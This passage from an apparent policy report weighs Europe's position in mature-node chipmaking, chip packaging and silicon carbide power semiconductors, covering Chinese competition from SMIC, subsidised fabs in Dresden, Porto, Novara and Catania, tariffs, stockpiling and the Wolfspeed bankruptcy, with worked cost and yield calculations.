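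China's chip factories are full because of real demand, although public money probably explains a large part of what China built. The OECD put support for Chinese chipmakers at nearly 10% of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, not counting state shareholdings. At that rate, SMIC would receive about $320 million a quarter. Its operating profit in the third quarter was $710 million, so it would still have made money without the support. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about $240 million of support and $350 million of profit, which would have left a much smaller profit without the support.

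The danger for Europe comes when demand falls. SMIC earns about $1,008 for each 20-centimetre wafer and spends about $740 to make it, of which roughly $310 is depreciation on machines it has already bought. It could therefore cut its average price by more than half, to about $430, and still cover the cash cost of production. Any chipmaker that has paid for its machines can do this for a while, but one with patient state shareholders can do it for longer.

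SMIC is also moving into Europe's best markets. Industrial and car chips rose from 11.9% to 19.3% of its wafer revenue in a year. Since total sales grew by a third, its sales in this category more than doubled. The category is broad, so not all of that growth came from cars.

### Did export controls push China towards older nodes?

The argument is that American export controls created a competitor for Infineon and NXP. Since October 2022 the rules have kept Chinese factories from buying many tools for logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, while most tools for 28 nm have remained available, so money that could not go into factories for advanced chips went into factories for older chips.

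SMIC announced its large 28 nm projects in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin between July 2020 and August 2022, before the October 2022 rules, so those rules probably didn't prompt them. Earlier restrictions may have influenced the projects, because SMIC had been unable to get an EUV machine since 2019 and the US added it to the Entity List in December 2020. But China also makes about a third of the world's cars and most of its consumer electronics, and would have wanted these chips anyway.

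A TrendForce forecast from the time, however, suggested that uncertainty over export licences was holding back China's mature-node factories as well as its advanced ones. It expected Chinese foundries' share of 12-inch wafer capacity to rise from 24% in 2022 to 26% in 2026, or to 28% if governments approved exports of equipment for 40 and 28 nm (TelecomLead's *Chinese foundries to grow share in 12-inch wafer production capacity*).

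The controls probably raised the share of Chinese investment going into older nodes, and fear of further controls made companies buy machines early, which would help explain SMIC's spending in 2023. But the controls did not start the expansion, and lifting them now would not shrink it.

### The TSMC plant in Dresden

Europe's largest effort to hold its place in mature-node chips is the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), a joint venture building a foundry in Dresden. TSMC owns 70% and will run it, while Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each (I-Connect007's *TSMC, Bosch, Infineon, and NXP Establish Joint Venture*). The plant will produce 40,000 wafers a month, making 28/22 nm chips with flat transistors and 16/12 nm chips with three-dimensional ones (NXP's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab*). SMIC has been adding that much capacity about every thirteen months.

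Germany is paying €5 billion of the plant's cost of just over €10 billion. Under the wafer-cost formula used earlier for American factories, the capital cost per wafer at full capacity is about €4,200 without the aid and €2,100 with it. With the aid, the plant could therefore run at half capacity and have the same capital cost per wafer as it would at full capacity without aid. The aid comes to €2.5 million for each of the plant's roughly 2,000 jobs.

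EU rules limit such aid to the funding gap, so officials must have accepted in 2024 that the plant would earn back at most about half its cost. Prices for these chips have risen since. ESMC has agreed to share unexpected profits with Germany (European Commission, *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*, 2024), so taxpayers may recover some of the money.

ESMC held its topping-out ceremony on 14 September 2026, and its president said the project was on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026)). But the schedule looks tight. In late 2025 the press reported that machines would arrive from the second half of 2026 (TrendForce (2025)). ESMC now says that production machines will enter the cleanrooms in the second half of 2027 (dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026)), while the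 German trade agency GTAI (2026) still expected production to begin in 2027. TSMC needed about a year in Kumamoto to go from the first machines to volume production. Dresden could plausibly produce a few test wafers by the end of 2027, but volume production before 2028 is implausible. The plant is due to reach full capacity by 2029.

Unlike Magdeburg, the plant is meant for European car and industrial companies. Infineon and NXP already design microcontrollers and car processors for TSMC's 28 and 16 nm processes. They choose which foundry to use, and will lose money on their stakes in the plant if it stands idle. Much of its output will probably replace wafers they now buy from TSMC in Taiwan. That would add little to Europe's market share when companies are counted by headquarters, but it would protect carmakers against a blockade of Taiwan. The shift also suits TSMC, which wants to make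 fewer of these chips in Taiwan.

ESMC has promised to serve other customers, including start-ups and universities. Many of its dies will still have to go to Asia for packaging.

### Infineon and GlobalFoundries next door

Infineon opened its own €5 billion factory in Dresden on 2 July 2026, several months early. The plant makes power and analogue chips for cars, electricity grids and the power supplies of AI data centres (Infineon (2026)). A grant of up to €920 million covers less than a fifth of the cost. According to Silicon UK's *EU Approves Germany’s €920m Aid For Infineon Plant*, the factory qualified as the first in Europe able to switch quickly between the two types of chip while keeping its output high. That feature probably matters little to a carmaker waiting for parts. The factory is still a good investment, because Infineon knows the products, sells them under its own name and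 can turn to data centres when car sales are weak.

The American company GlobalFoundries held a topping-out ceremony in October for an extension to its Dresden plant (Die Sachsen News' *Globalfoundries feiert Richtfest für Erweiterungsbau* (2026)). It is spending €1.1 billion to raise the site's capacity to more than a million wafers a year by the end of 2028, over twice ESMC's planned output, and the Commission has approved €495 million of aid. Extending a working factory usually adds more capacity per euro than building a new one. GlobalFoundries complained in 2023 that the aid for ESMC would distort competition, and the complaint had some merit, because GlobalFoundries already made 28 and 22 nm chips in the same city. ESMC mainly adds a foundry for 16/12 nm chips, which Europe lacked.

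### What FD-SOI does better

GlobalFoundries' Dresden plant specialises in fully depleted silicon-on-insulator (FD-SOI), a European invention. An ordinary transistor sits in a thick block of silicon, and some current leaks through the silicon beneath it even when the transistor is off. FD-SOI reduces this leakage by placing the transistor in a film of silicon only a few nanometres thick, on top of an insulating layer.

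The insulator is thin enough for a voltage applied underneath to influence the transistor. One volt shifts the point at which the transistor switches on by roughly 80 millivolts, which changes leakage about tenfold. A chip can use this to run fast when it has work to do and save power when it is waiting. FD-SOI circuits also work at low supply voltages, and the energy of each switching operation depends on the square of that voltage. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 volts gives

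(0.5 / 0.8)² = 0.39

so each operation needs about 61% less energy, though the circuit runs more slowly. The insulator also helps radio circuits by reducing unwanted electrical coupling. FD-SOI is therefore well suited to car radar, wireless sensors and devices that run for years on a battery. For AI processors, three-dimensional transistors are better because they deliver more current from the same area.

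The French research institute CEA-Leti in Grenoble runs FAMES, an €830 million EU pilot line that aims to shrink FD-SOI to 10 nm and later 7 nm. The French company Soitec makes most of the special wafers, so Europe controls more of this supply chain than of almost any other. Customers are hard to find, however, because FD-SOI wafers cost more and designers can license fewer ready-made circuit blocks for them. France promised €2.9 billion of aid in 2023 for a joint factory of STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries in Crolles, near Grenoble, but press reports in 2025 said that GlobalFoundries had put its part on hold. FAMES may well produce an excellent 10 nm process, but it would not be surprising if Samsung, which already makes FD-SOI chips for STMicroelectronics, were the first to sell it in volume.

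### Tariffs on Chinese chips

The United States already charges a 50% tariff on Chinese semiconductors. In December 2025 it added a second tariff under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. The rate is zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a level not yet announced. The US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) justifies the tariff by citing China's industrial plans. The last published plan aimed for 56% of the international chip market and 80% of the domestic one. The tariff covers diodes, transistors, processors and memory, as well as the silicon used to make wafers.

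The US tariff on Chinese chips does not cover products that contain them (JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip*). If a control unit contains $10 of Chinese chips, a company that imports the chips and assembles the unit in Ohio pays $5 in tariffs at the existing 50% rate. A competitor that imports the finished unit pays no chip tariff. Because most chips cross borders inside other products, the tariff does little to reduce dependence on China and gives manufacturers a reason to move assembly abroad. Extending it to finished goods would close the gap, but customs officers would need to know the origin of every chip in those goods.

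The EU has committed in the World Trade Organization to zero tariffs on most chips. To impose duties, it would have to show that dumped or subsidised Chinese chips were injuring European producers. That would be difficult in 2026, when Infineon, Texas Instruments and China's Yangjie have raised their prices (Chen 2026, in *Beyond GPUs*). The EU could still collect evidence on costs and state support now, so that a case doesn't take years to prepare when prices fall.

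### Procurement rules, second sources and stockpiles

Procurement rules restrict buyers rather than imports. From December 2027 American federal agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC for critical uses. The Chips Act 2.0 has a milder, optional criterion. Either rule obliges suppliers to trace their chips, which is expensive the first time but useful afterwards. Such rules will protect power grids and hospitals far better than carmakers such as Volkswagen, because governments buy few cars.

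If a second source is required, a manufacturer must test a replacement part before it needs one. If the tests for a simple diode cost €200,000 and the company builds 10 million control units with it, the tests add two cents per unit. For a maker of 100,000 industrial controllers, they add €2 each, 100 times the price of a two-cent diode. Microcontrollers are much harder to replace, because a different make usually requires new software and safety checks. For these, it is more realistic to have the same chip approved in two factories. ESMC could help because it will use TSMC's processes, so a design already produced in Taiwan should need relatively little change.

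The cost of a stockpile depends on which chips it holds. World car-chip sales come to roughly $800 per vehicle, so a manufacturer of a million cars a year would spend $400 million on a six-month supply of all its chips. If capital, storage and obsolescence cost 10% of that a year, holding the stockpile would add about $40 to the cost of each car. Each car uses $40 worth of simple parts of the kind Nexperia sells, and stockpiling only those would add $2.

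The timing of stockpiling also matters. 张 recounts that carmakers and their suppliers doubled their usual three-month stocks during the shortage of 2020 to 2022. Adding three months' stock within one year raises demand by a quarter, and using it up later lowers demand by as much. Chipmakers' own inventories then passed 200 days of sales, and the prices of some simple parts fell by more than 30%. Requiring every carmaker to build a reserve in 2027 would make the present shortage worse. Phasing in stocks of cheap components over several years would be the best value of all these measures.

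### The four questions for mature nodes

Europe clearly does well in mature-node chips already, and its chip companies can fill factories with their own designs. Cost is a greater concern. SMIC's average price is about $2,270 for a 30-centimetre wafer, while ESMC's capital cost alone, even after the subsidy, is about €2,100, or roughly $2,400. The comparison is unfair to ESMC, because SMIC's average includes many older and cheaper chips and its machines are partly paid off. Still, ESMC's Dresden plant will not win customers who care only about price, so it will have to rely on quality, proximity and carmakers' reluctance to change suppliers.

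That reluctance is weakest in China, where Infineon and NXP each make roughly a third of their sales. Chinese carmakers develop new models in about half the time European ones take, so they reconsider their choice of chips more often, and their government encourages them to buy domestic ones. Yole Group's *Infineon Technologies, NXP, and STMicroelectronics Face Rising Competition* finds Chinese suppliers advancing quickly in chips for dashboards and driver assistance. European companies will probably lose share in China first, starting with simple power components and basic microcontrollers, and subsidies for plants in Dresden cannot prevent this. The lost sales would also leave them less money for research on the products where they lead.

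A mature-node factory cut off from its suppliers would suffer more slowly than a leading-edge one. It also uses American and Japanese machines, but many are older types that can be bought second-hand and repaired by independent firms, and its processes change little from year to year. Europe's car industry has a more urgent gap in the production steps after the wafer leaves the factory.

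## Whether Europe can compete in packaging

Packaging protects a fragile bare die and gives it contacts large enough and far enough apart to solder onto an ordinary circuit board. For decades it was the first step that chip companies moved to Asia, because it needed many workers and earned little. Packaging an AI processor, by contrast, requires cleanrooms and many of the same kinds of machine as a wafer factory. Europe lacks capacity in both kinds of packaging, but for different reasons.

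### Conventional and advanced packaging

To package a simple car chip, a plant grinds the wafer thin, saws it into dies and glues each die to a leadframe, a stamped piece of copper that forms the legs of the package. A machine connects the die to the legs with gold or copper wires thinner than a hair. Another machine moulds plastic around the die. The plant then cuts the packages apart and tests them.

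In a flip-chip package, the die lies face down, and solder bumps across its whole surface replace the wires. The bumps connect it to a substrate, a small circuit board with many layers. Amkor, an American company and the world's second-largest OSAT, counts all flip-chip work as advanced. Its *Form 10-K* puts "Advanced Products" at 83% of its $6.7 billion of sales in 2025, but many of those packages hold a single phone chip. Advanced packaging in the stricter sense joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one.

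Amkor Technology reported an operating margin of only 7.0% in its 2025 annual results, even with so much flip-chip work. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Amkor takes in about $218,000 for each of its 30,800 employees, and that has to cover materials and machines as well as wages.

### How chips are joined

In its original form, TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") uses an interposer, a slice of silicon with fine wiring but no transistors. The factory etches deep holes into a silicon wafer, fills them with copper and builds the wiring on top. It then places the processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the wafer, on solder bumps roughly 40 micrometres apart, and fills the gaps with resin. It grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper appears, saws the wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate. For Blackwell, TSMC uses a version with small silicon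 bridges set in resin, because a single interposer large enough for the chip is hard to make and breaks easily.

Hybrid bonding joins chips without solder. The factory polishes two surfaces, each with copper pads set in glass-like insulator, until they are flat to within about a nanometre. It treats them with plasma and presses them together, and the insulators stick at room temperature. Heating then makes the copper expand and fuse. The pads can be 8 micrometres apart instead of 40, which allows 25 times as many connections in the same area. But a speck of dust a micrometre across can hold the surfaces apart over a much wider patch, so the room has to be about as clean as a wafer factory.

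Panel-level packaging assembles chip packages on a large square panel instead of a round wafer. One machine sets tested dies on a square carrier, and another moulds resin around them. The plant then builds copper wiring over the dies and resin, adds solder balls, removes the carrier and cuts the panel up. If each package is 5 cm square, a round 30 cm wafer has room for 21, while a panel 60 cm square has room for 144. The panel fits nearly seven times as many packages on five times the area because square packages leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer. But large panels warp as they heat and cool, which shifts the dies out of line with the wiring.

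### What splitting a chip saves

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula gives 45% for an 8 cm² die and 82% for a 2 cm² die. Splitting the large die into four small ones reduces waste only if the factory tests them before packaging, because it then discards 2 cm² of silicon for a defect instead of 8. If it packaged four untested dies together, all four would work 0.82⁴ = 45% of the time, as often as the single large die.

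On a $20,000 wafer, each good large die costs about $690. The same wafer has room for about 306 small dies, of which 250 work, so a set of four costs $320. The designer saves $370, before the cost of assembly.

Assembly losses can cancel out that gain. Suppose each processor also needs eight HBM stacks and other parts costing $3,000 in total, and that one misplaced die or stack ruins the package. A processor with one large die then needs nine successful placements, while one with four small dies needs twelve.

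| Success rate of each placement | Cost per working package, one large die | Cost per working package, four small dies | Saving from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,690 | $3,320 | $370 |
| 99% | $4,040 | $3,750 | $290 |
| 97% | $4,850 | $4,790 | about $70 |
| 95% | $5,850 | $6,140 | –$290 |

Splitting a chip into smaller dies costs more than it saves if the packaging yield is below about 96.5%. Experienced packagers should be well above that level, but a new plant may not be, and its customer loses expensive memory with every failed package. The links between the dies also take up area and use power.

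Designers have other reasons to split a processor into several dies. They have to if it is too large for a single lithography exposure. Splitting also lets them keep circuits that gain little from a new node, such as those for external connections, on a cheaper one.

### Who packages the world's chips

The ten largest OSATs had combined revenue of $41.56 billion in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025). Lapedus reports their individual shares from the same ranking in *ASE, Amkor Top OSAT Rankings But China Gains Ground*.

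| Headquarters | Companies | Share of the top ten's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | ASE (44.6%), Powertech, KYEC, ChipMOS | 54% |
| China | JCET (12%), Tongfu (8%), HT-Tech, WiseRoad | 28.5% |
| United States | Amkor | 15% |
| South Korea | Hana Micron | 2% |

ASE's share in the ranking is too high because its revenue includes assembling electronic products for other companies. That business made up 39% of ASE's sales in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). If the proportion was the same in 2024, excluding it would leave ASE with about a third of the total. The ranking also leaves out TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which package their own advanced chips.

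Packaging companies often do most of their work outside their home countries. Amkor is American, but about 95% of its employees are in the Asia-Pacific region, 4% in Europe and 1% in the United States. Outside estimates put less than 5% of the world's packaging capacity in Europe. Much of that belongs to chipmakers that package their own products, such as STMicroelectronics in Malta and Infineon in Hungary.

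### CoWoS and the supply of AI processors

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The research group Epoch AI uses outside estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. In June 2026, TrendForce reported investors' estimates that TSMC would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month during the year and that OSATs would add 50,000 to 60,000. A wafer holds about sixteen packages of Blackwell's size, so 130,000 wafers a month would hold roughly two million such processors.

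Packaging held back the supply of AI processors for so long because packaging capacity was much smaller than the supply of advanced wafers. One leading-edge wafer yields about 29 good dies of Blackwell's size, enough for fourteen processors, which roughly fill one CoWoS wafer. Epoch AI estimates the supply of advanced wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million for 2025, or about 280,000 a month. CoWoS capacity averaged around 55,000 wafers a month that year. TSMC could have switched wafers from phone chips to AI processors, but it could not have packaged many more processors.

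That bottleneck is easing. In June, the same investors estimated the CoWoS shortfall at about 20% and expected it to halve by the end of 2026. European plants that open around 2030 should not assume the shortage will last until then.

### European machines and a pilot line

Europe is much stronger in making packaging machines than in packaging chips. BESI of the Netherlands leads in machines that place individual dies for hybrid bonding. EV Group of Austria leads in bonding whole wafers to each other. SUSS of Germany makes equipment that glues a wafer to a temporary support so that a factory can thin it, a step required for both HBM and CoWoS. Another Austrian company, AT&S, makes substrates for large processors.

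These companies earn much higher margins than most packagers. BESI kept about 65% of its 2024 sales after production costs, compared with 14% at Amkor in 2025. But they sell mostly to Asia, and BESI builds most of its machines in Malaysia. Hybrid bonding has also spread more slowly than its suppliers hoped. In 2024 the memory industry relaxed the height limit for the next generation of HBM, which let manufacturers keep using solder bumps.

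The EU's pilot line for packaging, APECS, started in December 2024 with €730 million for four and a half years. Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation coordinates ten partners in eight countries. They develop ways of combining small dies made with different processes, and companies can have prototypes made there. One partner, the Portuguese laboratory INL, had already worked with Amkor on a €67.5 million national project that included advanced packaging. INL's *Agenda Microeletrónica* (2024) puts the laboratory's share at €1.4 million, so the project linked research and manufacturing only weakly.

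The European Commission calls packaging a "strategic weakness" in its plans for the Chips Act 2.0. Besides the packaging and testing plant for European industry, it suggests an advanced packaging plant to complement new wafer factories. Companies headquartered in the EU are supposed to be the main participants in such projects. None of the ten largest OSATs would qualify, so the Commission would have to make an exception to its rule or rely on companies with much less experience of packaging chips for other firms.

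### Porto, Novara and Wrocław

| Plant | Cost | Public aid | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, near Porto (expansion) | €150 million | Unclear | Expansion due to finish in 2027 |
| Silicon Box, Novara | €3.2 billion | €1.3 billion | In design; construction due to start in early 2027 |
| Intel, near Wrocław | $4.6 billion | About $1.9 billion promised | Cancelled in July 2025 |

Amkor's Portuguese site is the most important outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) plant in the EU. Amkor Technology's *Amkor Portugal* dates the start of the site's expansion to the end of 2023. The Portuguese government's *420 million euros in investment and one thousand new jobs* (2025) lists the expansion among projects approved in 2024 but does not specify an amount of aid. The state's *Beneficiary form* (2026) records €14 million of recovery funds for two Amkor projects, which may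 be separate from the expansion.

Infineon agreed to put its own engineers beside a dedicated production line in Porto, with a start planned for the first half of 2025 (Infineon, 2024). The first production lines were in place by March 2026, according to a press summary by the news aggregator Ground News (2026). GlobalFoundries, the other large partner, planned to move a packaging line to Porto from its Dresden factory, IC-Online reports, so some of Porto's new capacity already existed in Europe.

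Silicon Box, a Singapore company founded in 2021, plans to build a panel-level packaging plant in Novara, west of Milan. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Invitalia* reported on 1 October 2026 that Italy had approved the funding, but the company still needed a permit to build. A symbolic foundation stone was laid on 9 November. The regional government has set aside €9 million for water, fibre-optic cables and a construction road, according to the same agency's *Piemonte*. When the Commission approved the aid in 2024, it expected the plant to reach its full capacity of about 10,000 panels a week in 2033.

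Evertiq's *Silicon Box’s Italian chiplet plant moves into design phase* (2026) reports that Silicon Box has shipped more than a billion units from Singapore. That is good evidence that the company can run panels in volume. It also suggests that most of the units were small, since AI processors are not sold in such large numbers.

Intel's Polish plant was supposed to package wafers from Ireland and Magdeburg. When the Magdeburg project stalled, the plant lost one of its two planned sources of wafers, and Intel chose to concentrate on its existing packaging sites in Malaysia and Vietnam. Neither Poland nor Germany had paid the aid for its Intel plant.

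### Whether packaging is an easier way in

Packaging is cheaper to enter than leading-edge manufacturing. The Novara plant costs less than a sixth of the lowest estimate for the Commission's leading-edge factory, and it needs no EUV machines. Silicon Box began volume production within a few years of its founding, which no new company has managed at the leading edge.

The low cost also attracts competitors, which is one reason packagers earn so little. Wages are the obstacle for conventional packaging. Nexperia ships about nine million components a year for each of its 12,500 or so employees. If employing someone in Europe costs $40,000 a year more than in Asia, moving all that work to Europe would add almost half a cent per component. That is more than a fifth of the price of a two-cent part, and a buyer comparing quotes would go elsewhere. For a car with 2,000 such parts, the increase is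 about $9, which is very little compared with the cost of stopping the production line. The estimate is probably too high, because it also counts Nexperia's wafer and office staff.

In advanced packaging, wages matter less than trust. A designer who hands over a $3,000 set of dies and memory wants a packager with a long record of not damaging them. TSMC can supply both the wafer and the package and take responsibility for both. It has begun to share the work with Amkor, which has been in business since 1968. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) describes their agreement to expand capacity in America. It is easier for an established OSAT to enter advanced packaging than for a government starting from nothing.

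### Whether a plant needs factories and customers nearby

The distance between a wafer factory and a packaging plant is hardly a commercial obstacle. A finished 30-centimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams and can be worth $20,000, so air freight costs very little relative to its value. The first Blackwell wafers from Arizona crossed the Pacific for packaging, and Malaysia built a large packaging industry on dies made elsewhere.

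Committed customers matter much more. Amkor Technology announced in September 2026 that it had raised its planned investment in Arizona to $12 billion after customers' commitments exceeded the space in the first phase. Nvidia is prepaying $1.5 billion for capacity there, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (2026). Amkor is also spending 3 trillion won (about $2 billion) in South Korea, according to EconoTimes' *Amkor Triples Investment in Gwangju Chip Packaging to 3 Trillion Won* (2026). The Arizona project is about 70 times the size of the Porto expansion.

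Subsidies do not explain that difference well. NIST's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, a US Commerce Department page, lists a grant of up to $407 million, about 3% of the enlarged project. Amkor can also claim the 35% American tax credit, which brings the total close to the 41% that Italy offers Silicon Box. The Novara project lacks a customer like Nvidia that pays in advance.

The optimistic forecast used earlier for a European leading-edge factory was ten million processors a year. If all of them came in packages 5 cm square, they would fill about 1,300 panels a week, or 13% of the number Novara is supposed to process. The Novara plant will therefore need many smaller and simpler products, or customers outside Europe.

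Nearby wafer factories matter for security. If a blockade stopped shipments from Taiwan, an advanced packaging plant in Italy would have no HBM and no leading-edge dies, except perhaps dies from Intel in Ireland. A conventional plant in Portugal could carry on with wafers from Dresden, Hamburg or Crolles. Wafer factories also depend on packaging plants, as Nexperia found when it had wafers in Europe and most of its packaging in China.

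### The four questions for packaging

| Question | Conventional packaging | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Does Europe already do this well? | On a small scale, in Porto and in chipmakers' own plants | Excellent machines and research; little volume production |
| Would European buyers fill the factory? | Yes, if carmakers accept slightly higher prices | A small plant, perhaps; not one the size of Novara |
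| Can a subsidy close the cost gap? | A construction grant helps little, because higher wages recur every year | Probably for the building; not for a poor assembly yield |
| Who could still cut it off? | Asian suppliers of leadframes and moulding resin, though a plant can stock both | Taiwan and South Korea, through dies and HBM; Asian substrate makers |

American rules are a smaller worry for either kind. Silicon Box was not on the 2025 list of approved packagers, but approved and authorised chip designers can still use it.

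Conventional packaging is the better buy for supply security. Italy's €1.3 billion would pay the entire cost of eight expansions like the one in Porto. The aid would have to take a different form, though, because subsidizing a building does not cover European wages. Governments could pay a plant each year to keep lines tested and ready for car parts, or carmakers could sign long-term contracts and treat the extra few dollars per car as an insurance premium.

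A smaller first plant that packages car processors and radar chips would fit European demand for advanced packaging better than the full-size plant planned for Novara. Panel capacity can grow in stages, so Silicon Box and Italy can still build the first line and wait for orders before adding the rest.

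## Whether Europe can compete in compound semiconductors

European companies are among the largest makers of silicon carbide power chips. Silicon carbide, gallium nitride and indium phosphide are compound semiconductors, meaning that each is made of two or more elements. Wafers of these materials are harder to make than silicon wafers, so chipmakers use them mainly for jobs that silicon does badly or not at all. Making chips from them doesn't require EUV machines or a leading-edge process, so Europe starts from a much better position than in digital chips.

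### What silicon cannot do

A power transistor has to block a high voltage when it is off and should have as little resistance as possible when it is on, because resistance turns electricity into heat. Every material has a breakdown field, the strongest electric field it can withstand before it starts to conduct.

| Material | Breakdown field, million volts per cm | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 0.3 | Most chips, including most power chips |
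| Silicon carbide | 2.5 | Electric-car drives, fast chargers, solar and grid equipment |
| Gallium nitride | 3.3 | Phone chargers, data-centre power supplies, radar |
| Indium phosphide | 0.5 | Lasers and light detectors for optical fibre |

For a simple switch, the lowest possible resistance of one square centimetre is

R = 4V² / (ε μ E³)

V is the voltage to be blocked, and E is the breakdown field. The mobility μ describes how easily electrons move, and the permittivity ε describes how much charge the material holds at a given field. E is cubed for two reasons. The layer that blocks the voltage must be 2V/E thick, so a higher breakdown field allows a thinner layer. That layer can also contain more of the added atoms that supply electrons, in proportion to E².

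Cars with 800-volt batteries usually need switches that block 1,200 volts. In silicon, the layer that blocks this voltage has to be 2 × 1,200 / 300,000 = 0.008 cm thick, or 80 micrometres. In silicon carbide, 9.6 micrometres is enough. Silicon carbide's breakdown field is 8.3 times as high as silicon's, which alone would cut the layer's resistance by a factor of about 580, but its lower mobility and permittivity reduce that factor to about 300.

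The practical gain is much smaller, because carmakers would otherwise use a silicon IGBT. An IGBT lowers its resistance by flooding the thick layer with extra charge, but clearing that charge every time it switches off wastes energy. Silicon carbide avoids most of that loss and gives an electric car a few per cent more range. At higher voltages, it suits grid batteries, solar inverters and truck chargers. Semiconductor Today's *Navitas unveils UHV SiC power module for energy and grid infrastructure* describes 2,300-volt modules for these markets.

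Gallium nitride is best at switching fast, mostly at 650 volts and below. Electrons move easily in the very thin sheet they form where gallium nitride meets a related material. Faster switching allows smaller coils and capacitors, which is why phone chargers have shrunk. In radar, gallium nitride transistors produce strong radio signals from a small area.

AI data centres need both materials. eeNews Europe's *SiC raw materials rise as 6 inch substrates face price war* describes a move towards 800-volt direct current in large data centres. A one-megawatt rack draws about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts and 1,250 at 800 volts. In the same cable, losses would fall by a factor of (800/54)², or about 220.

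Lasers built on indium phosphide emit at 1.55 micrometres, the wavelength at which optical fibre loses the least light. Silicon is transparent at this wavelength, so a silicon chip can guide and modulate the light. But silicon barely emits light itself, so the laser has to be made from another material.

### From crystal to module

Factories pull silicon crystals from a melt, but silicon carbide does not melt at ordinary pressure. They instead heat silicon carbide powder to more than 2,000 °C in a closed crucible, and the vapour settles on a seed crystal. After a week or more the crystal is only a few centimetres thick, while a silicon crystal can be two metres long. A wire saw then cuts the silicon carbide into wafers and turns much of the expensive material into dust. Infineon can split off wafers with less waste and has shown in Dresden that its method works on 30-centimetre crystals,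 according to Evertiq's *Infineon processes first 300 mm SiC wafers into working power devices* (2026).

Another machine grows the thin, pure layer that will block the voltage. Germany is giving a small company, Element 3-5, €353 million for a plant that specialises in this step, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*. Such a plant still needs a supply of crystals. A chip factory then makes the transistors, and a packaging plant connects several dies in a module that can carry hundreds of amperes.

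European companies are strongest in the last two steps. STMicroelectronics got an early lead by supplying Tesla's Model 3, which used 48 silicon carbide dies in the main inverter that powers its motor. In 2022 STMicroelectronics had about 37% of the world market for silicon carbide power devices and Infineon had 18%, according to Yole figures reproduced by the circuit-board supplier ALLPCB. Europe also grows some silicon carbide crystals. Its largest producer, SiCrystal in Nuremberg, belongs to Rohm of Japan, and STMicroelectronics bought the Swedish company Norstel in 2019.

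### Cheap wafers and the Wolfspeed bankruptcy

Chinese companies have taken over much of the first step, making silicon carbide wafers. SICC and TanKeBlue together hold about half of the world market for 15-centimetre (6-inch) wafers, according to All About Industries' *The AI boom saves the SiC industry*. SemiMedia reported that leading Chinese suppliers charged less than $500 a wafer in the third quarter of 2024, while other suppliers asked as much as $850. Its *Surplus in SiC substrate market leads to significant price decline in 2024* (2024) gives a price of $400 to $450, below an estimated production cost of $500, but dates that price to the end of 2023, probably a slip for 2024. Competition was still holding prices down in the second quarter of 2026, according to Procurement Resource's *Silicon Carbide (SiC) Wafer Price Trends*.

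Low prices hurt companies that grow crystals and help those that buy them. If an inverter needs 48 dies of 25 mm² each, and 70% of the dies on a wafer work, a 15-centimetre wafer supplies about nine cars. Paying $500 for the wafer instead of $850 then saves about $38 a car. Infineon signed supply contracts with both SICC and TanKeBlue in 2023, so it has shared in that saving.

The price war hurt Wolfspeed, the American pioneer of silicon carbide. It had borrowed heavily to build factories for both wafers and devices, and in mid-2024 its new chip factory in New York State was running at about a fifth of capacity. TechInsights' *Commoditization Hits the SiC Industry* (2025) also points to slow sales of electric cars and Wolfspeed's high costs. Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2025 and emerged that September with about 70% less debt. Renesas, which had paid it a $2 billion deposit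 for ten years of wafers, expected to lose about ¥250 billion ($1.7 billion).

Germany narrowly avoided a similar loss. In 2023 Wolfspeed and the car-parts maker ZF announced a plant in Ensdorf, Saarland, for almost €3 billion, with more than €500 million of public money. ZF withdrew in October 2024 and Wolfspeed shelved the project. If the plant had been built, it would have entered a market with too many factories. A second supplier in Europe would have been useful, but Wolfspeed probably had too much debt to fill that role.

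The market has improved since. TechInsights' *Power SiC 2025-2031* (2026) forecast a recovery in 2026, led by electric cars and perhaps data centres. Wolfspeed is also turning to data centres and giving up its 15-centimetre wafer lines, according to TrendForce's *Wafer Capacity Set to Surge* (2026).

### Catania, Villach and Kulim

STMicroelectronics is building Europe's largest silicon carbide project in Catania, Sicily, where it is to carry out every step from crystal to module. Evertiq's *STMicroelectronics bags EUR 2bn of state aid for Italy plant* originally put the start of production in 2026 and full capacity by 2033. The company has since become more cautious in its plans, as the current figures in Cataniaoggi's *STMicroelectronics Catania SiC Campus* (2026) show.

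| | Plan of 2024 | Plan at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| Public aid | €2 billion | Up to €2 billion |
| Output of 20-centimetre wafers | 15,000 a week by 2033 | 5,000 a week by the end of 2028; 10,000 and then 15,000 in 2029–2034 if the market allows |

The higher cost may not be an overrun. It includes €700 million that STMicroelectronics spent between 2021 and 2026, according to il Giornale's *StM, Italia al centro. Piano da 10 miliardi* (2026). That is close to the €730 million budget of a separate crystal and wafer plant in Catania, for which the Commission approved €292.5 million of aid in 2022. It is more worrying that the company has spent only about an eighth of the total by the year production was supposed to begin.

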